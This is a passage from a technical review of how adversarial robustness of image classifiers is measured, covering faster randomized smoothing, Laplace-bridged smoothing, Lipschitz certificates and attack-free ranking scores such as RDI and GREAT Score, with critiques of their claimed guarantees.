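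An evaluator who needs adversarial accuracy at a single budget can reduce computation further, because they only need to know whether $p$ exceeds $\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)$ for each image. For a budget of 0.5 with $\sigma=0.5$, that threshold is 84.1%. A sample of 1,000 copies is enough if about 88% or more of them agree, so only images with shares between those two values need more copies. Voracek (2024) developed statistical tests that stop sampling early while keeping the guarantee. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, this method took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, and 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 123.5. Its certified accuracies were within about half a point of ordinary smoothing on networks trained with noise.

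Seferis and colleagues rely on such savings to apply smoothing to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. A second model judges whether each answer is harmful, and the vote counts those judgements. They prove that the usual radius remains valid if the judge is wrong less than half the time, but their proof assumes the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose the judge labels 30% of harmful answers harmless but never makes the opposite mistake. If only 40% of the answers are harmless, it will count 58% as harmless, and the program may certify the wrong majority.

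A more radical way to save votes is to train a second network to predict them. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) replaces 10,000 noisy passes per image with one pass through such a network, then subtracts a safety allowance calibrated on held-out images from the prediction. On CIFAR-10, this method certified 70.26% of test images at radius zero, compared with 70.88% for direct sampling.

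These results allow a failure probability of 25% instead of the usual 0.1%. In the worst case, a quarter of test images have radii that are too large, leaving only about 45% with a sound certificate. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier, not the surrogate. The surrogate is an ordinary network, and the calibration doesn't cover images that an adversary has altered, so an attack might change the surrogate's answer even where the smoothed classifier's stays the same.

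The surrogate doesn't save computation on a normal test set either. Generating its training data takes 10,000 noisy passes for each of roughly 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, about five times the work of sampling the 10,000 test images directly. Park and colleagues put the break-even point at 50,000 to 100,000 certified images.

### Replacing the votes with a linear approximation

Laplace-bridged smoothing, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, avoids running the network on noisy copies at all. For each image it works as follows:

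1. Run the network once and compute the derivatives of its last hidden layer with respect to the pixels.
2. Treat that layer as a linear function of the noise. Together with an estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights, this gives an approximately normal distribution for the class scores.
3. Convert the normal distribution into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. This conversion is the Laplace bridge.
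4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, which takes little computation, and count how often the predicted class has the highest probability.
5. Compute a confidence limit from this count and insert it in the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

The table gives certified accuracy in percent with $\sigma=0.5$. Lin and colleagues used a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer for ImageNet. For their own method, they trained both without noise.

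| Images | Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Sampling, trained without noise | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| | Sampling, trained with noise | 63.4 | 41.4 | 21.8 | 9.8 |
| | Laplace-bridged | 85.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet | Sampling, trained without noise | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 123.5 |
| | Sampling, trained with noise | 56.5 | 45.4 | 34.6 | 123.5 |
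| | Laplace-bridged | 67.0 | 58.2 | 46.5 | 10.8 |

The method is 14 times faster than sampling on CIFAR-10 and 11 times faster on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, it was 494 times faster for one network. It is still slow compared with an attack. On the larger machine, it takes as long as about 7,000 noisy passes of ordinary sampling on CIFAR-10 and 8,700 on ImageNet, whereas PGD-50 needs 100 passes.

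The method does not preserve formal guarantees, although Lin and colleagues say it does. The confidence limit accounts for the random error in sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, but not for the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. Their main theorem bounds the error of the third step, up to an unspecified constant and only when the scores vary little, but they give no bound on the error of the linear approximation in the second step.

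That error is likely to be enormous. The approximation requires small noise, but with $\sigma=0.5$ the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of $0.5\sqrt{3072}\approx28$, about half the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. In a two-class network, if we leave out the uncertainty in the weights and the Dirichlet step, the linearised margin is positive with probability $\Phi\big(M/(\sigma\|\nabla M\|)\big)$, where $M$ is the margin. Inserting this in the radius formula gives

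$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{M}{\sigma\|\nabla M\|}\right)\right)=\frac{M}{\|\nabla M\|}.$$

The noise level cancels, leaving the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, computed from one gradient. In the earlier one-pixel example, with a margin of $0.03-0.5t-50t^2$, this estimate was 0.06, although the predicted class changed at 0.02. With $\sigma=0.05$, the linear approximation predicts that 88% of the noisy copies are classified correctly, but only 38% are, so the smoothed classifier is wrong even before an attack.

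The published table is consistent with this. A certificate at radius 0.5 with $\sigma=0.5$ implies that at least 84.1% of an image's noisy copies are classified correctly. The Laplace-bridged method certifies 81.1% of CIFAR-10 images at this radius, while direct sampling confirms 0.8%, apparently on the same kind of network trained without noise. If the two networks are the same, about four in five images have a false certificate. Training with noise also slightly lowers the Laplace-bridged results, although it greatly increases the share of noisy copies that are actually classified correctly.

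The radius formula wouldn't apply even if the method were taken to certify a different classifier, the one that picks the class with the largest Dirichlet parameter, because that classifier's probabilities are not averages over noise. They depend on the network's scores and derivatives at a single point, which an adversary can change with a small perturbation. Lin and colleagues compare their certificates only with other certificates, so a few PGD runs against their classifier would be a useful test. Until then, its certified accuracy is probably a very optimistic estimate.

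### Smoothing and a Lipschitz certificate on the same network

Comparisons between smoothing and Lipschitz certificates usually involve different networks, so it's hard to separate the quality of the bound from that of the network. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* applies both to one network with a known Lipschitz constant. The network labels every pixel in 128 by 128 photographs of pets, and the paper measures the share of pixels certified as correct at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies per image to beat the Lipschitz certificate, and then took about 2,000 times as long. The researchers tuned the noise level $\sigma$ separately for each number of copies, so a poor choice of $\sigma$ doesn't explain the result.

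With enough noisy copies, smoothing gives a better bound than the single Lipschitz constant. This suggests that the constant gives too low a bound for many images, though the two methods certify different classifiers, since only smoothing uses the vote.

The same study used a separate network for each method on street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At a radius of 0.1, the Lipschitz network certified 81.80% of pixels in about 0.1 seconds per image. Smoothing certified 53.48% with 60 noisy copies and 83.13% with 80, taking about a minute per image in both cases, or roughly 600 times as long. Statistical tests for a million pixels probably took up most of that minute, since using 120 copies instead of 60 added only about three seconds. The factor of 600 therefore applies to segmentation and would be a poor estimate for an ordinary classifier, which needs only one test per image but many more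 noisy copies.

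## Scores that rank models without bounding their accuracy

Smoothing needs thousands of passes per image to certify a radius. A group of much cheaper methods gives up on bounding anything. They assign each network one score, and their inventors offer it as a substitute for attacks because it puts networks in nearly the same order as attacks do. The usual evidence is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between network $i$'s places in two rankings of $n$ networks, then

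$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

It is 1 for identical orders, near 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

### What a correct order leaves open

The formula uses only the networks' ranks. For example, five networks with the scores below might have any of three different sets of adversarial accuracies.

| Network | Score | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 2% | 41% | 2% |
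| B | 0.28 | 3% | 48% | 30% |
| C | 0.35 | 5% | 55% | 31% |
| D | 0.44 | 6% | 60% | 68% |
| E | 0.52 | 9% | 66% | 70% |

The rank correlation is 1 in every case. If the order still holds, a sixth network with a score of 0.40 belongs between C and D, so its adversarial accuracy is 5% to 6% in the first case, 55% to 60% in the second and 31% to 68% in the third. We can't tell from the scores which case is real. To find out, we would have to attack C and D on the same images at the same budget, and in the third case that would still leave a range of 37 points.

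### The Robustness Difference Index

Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, score a network by how tightly it groups its outputs. They run the test images through the network once and collect a feature vector $E(x)$ for each. They describe these vectors as the output of the penultimate layer but give them one entry per class, like the final scores. Let $\bar E_k$ be the average vector of the images that the network assigns to class $k$, and $\bar E_0$ the average of these $K$ class centres. Then

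$$D_{\text{intra}}=\frac1K\sum_{k}\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in k}\|E(x)-\bar E_k\|_2,\qquad D_{\text{inter}}=\frac1K\sum_k\|\bar E_k-\bar E_0\|_2,$$

$$\mathrm{RDI}=\frac{D_{\text{inter}}-D_{\text{intra}}}{\max(D_{\text{inter}},D_{\text{intra}})} .$$

If images lie an average of 3 units from their class centre and the class centres lie an average of 5 units from the overall centre, the index is 0.4. The index doesn't use the correct labels, so it is meaningful only for a network already known to be accurate, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

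The index was tested on six architectures, from AlexNet to DenseNet-161, for each of four image data sets, on the same six plus a vision transformer for Tiny-ImageNet, and on five speech recognizers. Within each of these six groups, the index ranked the networks in exactly the same order as their average accuracy under attack. The agreement does not hold across groups. An index of about 0.39 corresponds to 13% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, 9% on CIFAR-10 and 22% on CIFAR-100, where the attack budgets were 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01 respectively.

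The perfect orders are limited evidence because the attacks were weak. On CIFAR-10, PGD took ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.025 from its starting point, a quarter of the budget. Song and colleagues also averaged the results of four attacks instead of counting an image as broken when any of them succeeded. All these networks had ordinary training, yet Song and colleagues report adversarial accuracies of 9% to 25% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of more than 25/255, whereas Gomes measured 0% on an ordinary ResNet-18 at 8/255.

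*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) gives a similar example from ImageNet. Three ordinary networks kept between 0.25% and 2.77% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, and all fell to 0.00% under AutoAttack. The PGD ranking therefore reflected how well the attack had worked on each network. The index may well have predicted the same kind of difference in attack success for its 31 image classifiers.

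A fairer test is whether the index rises when a network becomes more robust. Song and colleagues retrained their image classifiers on PGD examples, and the index rose for almost all of them. This suggests that the index can distinguish adversarially trained networks from those with standard training, but it doesn't show that the index can rank adversarially trained networks against each other, which is necessary for a leaderboard.

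The index took 4.43 seconds on average, and PGD took 133.39, about 30 times as long. PGD ran for 40 steps on two of the data sets and ten on the other three. That averages 22 steps, or 44 passes per image, while the index needs one pass. PGD apparently ran every step, even after an attack had succeeded. Doldo and colleagues found that successful attacks usually need only two or three steps, so on networks this fragile, a version of PGD that stops at success might take only about five times as long as the index.

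### Two networks with the same outputs

The index depends only on a network's outputs for unaltered images, and no such score can bound adversarial accuracy, as a small example shows. Suppose each image has two pixels, $p_1$ and $p_2$, which are always 1 and 0.51 in class 1 and 0 and 0.49 in class 2. One network computes $p_1-0.5$, another computes $50\,(p_2-0.5)$, and each chooses class 1 if the result is positive. Both output 0.5 for every image of class 1 and −0.5 for every image of class 2.

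At a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the first network has an adversarial accuracy of 100% because no perturbation can fool it, while the other has 0% because a small change to the second pixel fools it on every image. But any score computed from their outputs on the unperturbed images is the same for both. A Lipschitz certificate can distinguish the networks because its constant is computed from their weights.

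### GREAT Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, claim a guarantee for a score of this kind. They replace the test set with images from a generative model $G$, which turns a list $z$ of normally distributed random numbers into an image of a requested class. If $f_k$ is the network's output for class $k$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $c$ is the requested class, the score of one image is

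$$g=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\max\Big\{f_c-\max_{k\ne c}f_k,\;0\Big\}.$$

GREAT Score is the average of $g$ over the generated images. Li and colleagues present it as a certified lower bound on the average $\ell_2$ distance to the nearest adversarial example. Even if this were true, the average would not give adversarial accuracy at a given budget, and neither does an average CLEVER score.

The proof does not support the claim because it misapplies a lemma about smoothing. If a function takes values between 0 and 1 and we average it over normally distributed inputs, the average changes by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ per unit that the centre of those inputs moves. Here the normally distributed input is $z$, but the proof applies the lemma to a perturbation of the image. The lemma does support a much weaker guarantee. If we add the same shift to every $z$, and the shift is shorter than the score, the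 network still classifies some of the resulting images correctly. The guarantee does not cover an adversary who changes pixels and chooses a different change for each image.

The two-pixel example refutes the theorem as stated. Suppose the generator produces those two images and the second network converts its result into a confident probability. The network's GREAT Score is then close to the maximum of $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$, although a change of just over 0.01 flips the classification of every image.

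A second theorem bounds the sampling error correctly but loosely. With the 500 images that Li and colleagues used, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the measured average is within about 0.8 of the true average. A standard inequality tightens this margin to 0.08.

### How well GREAT Score ranks networks

Li and colleagues scored 17 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench's $\ell_2$ leaderboard, and the scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the leaderboard. A 95% interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.9 if the networks were an independent random sample, but several share authors and training code. The correlation with AutoAttack results on the generated images was only 0.37. Two networks with similar leaderboard accuracies (74.50% and 72.91%) had very different scores (0.124 and 0.569).

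Calibration raised the correlation with the leaderboard to 0.90. It rescales the network's outputs by a constant, called the temperature, which makes all predictions more or less confident without changing any decision. Li and colleagues chose the temperature that best matched the distances found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, run for 200 iterations on each image. The 0.90 therefore depends on an attack that takes about 400 passes per image, four times as many as PGD-50. They also tried four ways of scaling the outputs, whose best correlations ranged from −0.50 to 0.90, and kept the highest.

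Li and colleagues' own calibrated results also show that the guarantee fails. Changing the temperature doesn't change any of a network's decisions, so it can't change the true distance to an adversarial example. For the network at the top of the table, 12.8% of the generated images were misclassified at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, so a valid radius for those is at most 0.5. The others can score at most 1.253, so the average can be no higher than 1.157, but the calibrated score is 1.216. The same calculation rules out the calibrated scores of ten of the 17 networks. Li and colleagues had compared individual uncalibrated scores with attack distances for 20 images and one robust network, and found no violation.

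The uncalibrated score took 0.007 to 0.038 seconds per image and AutoAttack took 3.6 to 61 seconds, so the score was about 450 to 1,800 times faster. Because the score needs only the network's outputs, Li and colleagues could also apply it to six online services that guess a person's gender from a photograph.

In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) tried to remove the attack from the calibration by choosing the temperature at which the scores best match clean accuracy. They reproduced the uncalibrated correlation of 0.66 and reported 0.87 after calibration. However, the calibrated scores in their results table give only about 0.52, so the calibration appears to have made the ranking worse. They also split the score by class and found that cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 networks. The class scores may be a useful hint about where a network is weak, but the paper wrongly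 describes them as certified.

### A test on unrelated photographs

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, compared several scores under harsher conditions, using ten unlabelled photographs of faces or places unrelated to the networks' task. They measured how often each score put a pair of networks in the same order as PGD-50. GREAT Score did so for 49% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. CLEVER reached 81% on classifiers, and a linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary reached 79%. GREAT Score was designed for hundreds of images of known classes, so this result is weak evidence of how well it works in its intended use. The comparison suggests scores that use gradients rank networks better on unfamiliar images.

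Wang and colleagues' own score, Structural Gradient Alignment, measures how well the edges in a photograph overlap with the edges in a map of the loss gradient. It takes one gradient per image, plus a forward pass to get the network's prediction. The score ordered an average of 84% of network pairs correctly over all the tests and about 87% on classifiers, where it still reversed roughly one pair in eight. When the researchers used the correct order to pick the best of 4,608 settings, the share rose to 98%, but a close fit is easy to find with so many settings and only five to 14 networks in a group. They make no claim about comparisons between groups with different tasks or norms, and they call a general theoretical link between the score and robustness an open problem.

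### Margins measured against gradients

Another kind of score compares an image's margin with how fast the class scores change. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, count the test images for which

$$M(x)<\varepsilon\Big(\|\nabla F_y(x)\|_1+\max_k\|\nabla F_k(x)\|_1\Big),$$

where $M$ is the margin and $F_k$ the score of class $k$. They call such images potentially misclassified. A lower share suggests a more robust network.

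The share of images that meet the condition is a lower bound on the share that would fail a certificate computed from the exact Lipschitz constants, because each score's constant is at least as large as its gradient norm at any one image. It doesn't bound adversarial accuracy. The gradients can change elsewhere in the ball, so the condition can wrongly mark an image as vulnerable or as robust.

Kanai and colleagues used the share of potentially misclassified images to investigate defences that give extra weight to difficult training images. Almost all of these defences did better than plain adversarial training under PGD but worse under AutoAttack. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, plain adversarial training kept 48.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while three of the defences, MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL, kept 37% to 40%. Most of the defences also had a higher share of potentially misclassified images, which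 they attribute to small margins. The share, which is computed without an attack, was therefore a better indicator of this weakness than PGD, the weaker of the two attacks. Kanai and colleagues chart the comparison but report no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to say how reliably the share ranks networks of similar robustness.

Computing the count takes one gradient per class. On CIFAR-10 that is 11 passes per image, about a ninth of the work of PGD-50, but on CIFAR-100 it is 101 passes, which saves nothing over PGD-50.

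The margin alone takes less compute and sometimes works. According to *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024), it closely tracks the distance to the decision boundary in some robust networks, which the paper calls strongly margin-consistent. In others, the relationship differs so much between classes that the margin is a poor substitute for the distance. An evaluator has to measure some of the distances in a new network to know which kind it is.

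### Why a correlation may not survive a new defence

Adversarial training tends to lower gradients, make predictions less confident and raise accuracy under attack, all at once. Among networks trained this way, almost any of these quantities can look like a measure of robustness. The pattern fails for defences that change one quantity without the others, and for ordinary training. An undefended network that is 95% accurate and nearly certain of its answers would get a GREAT Score of up to 1.19, twice the highest uncalibrated score among the 17 networks, but its adversarial accuracy would be near zero. Li and colleagues left out networks with zero robust accuracy, so their correlation could not be used to detect this problem.

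Clean accuracy, which Shah and colleagues used for calibration, fails in the same way. They warn that its link with robustness may not hold across very different architectures, but it can also fail within one architecture. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four fast training methods on the same type of CIFAR-10 network. At 2/255 and 4/255, the network trained on plain FGSM examples had the highest clean accuracy and the second-highest accuracy under AutoAttack. At 8/255, it again had the highest clean accuracy, 84.89%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%. Another method had 79.81% clean accuracy and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

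The correlation with AutoAttack also depends on which networks are compared. In the ImageNet comparison by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, the average gradient norm was between 2,408 and 3,892 for the three ordinary networks and between 34 and 57 for three adversarially trained ones. That gap alone would produce a high correlation. The differences among the ordinary networks don't reflect differences in adversarial accuracy, which was zero for all three. A small gradient could even be mistaken for robustness. The few images on which PGD failed against the ordinary ResNet-50 had an average gradient norm of 0.03, about a hundred-thousandth of the norm on the other images, yet AutoAttack succeeded on all of them. This looks like gradient masking on individual images.

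The choice of reference attack or perturbation budget can also change the result. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.64 between two attack protocols' rankings of a large collection of image classifiers, because the accuracy of nearly all of them collapsed under AutoAttack. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the correlation between a benchmark score and robust accuracy sometimes changed markedly with the perturbation budget.

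Training a network to do well on a score is a harder test of the score, and it sometimes produces a robust network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalized the gradient norm on unaltered images and used no attacks during training. Their vision transformer kept 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training, and had slightly higher clean accuracy. Reducing the gradient norm evidently contributed to robustness there, rather than only correlating with it. The same penalty barely improved a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, whose gradient can change abruptly a short distance from the image, but it worked much better once they replaced the ReLUs with smooth activations.
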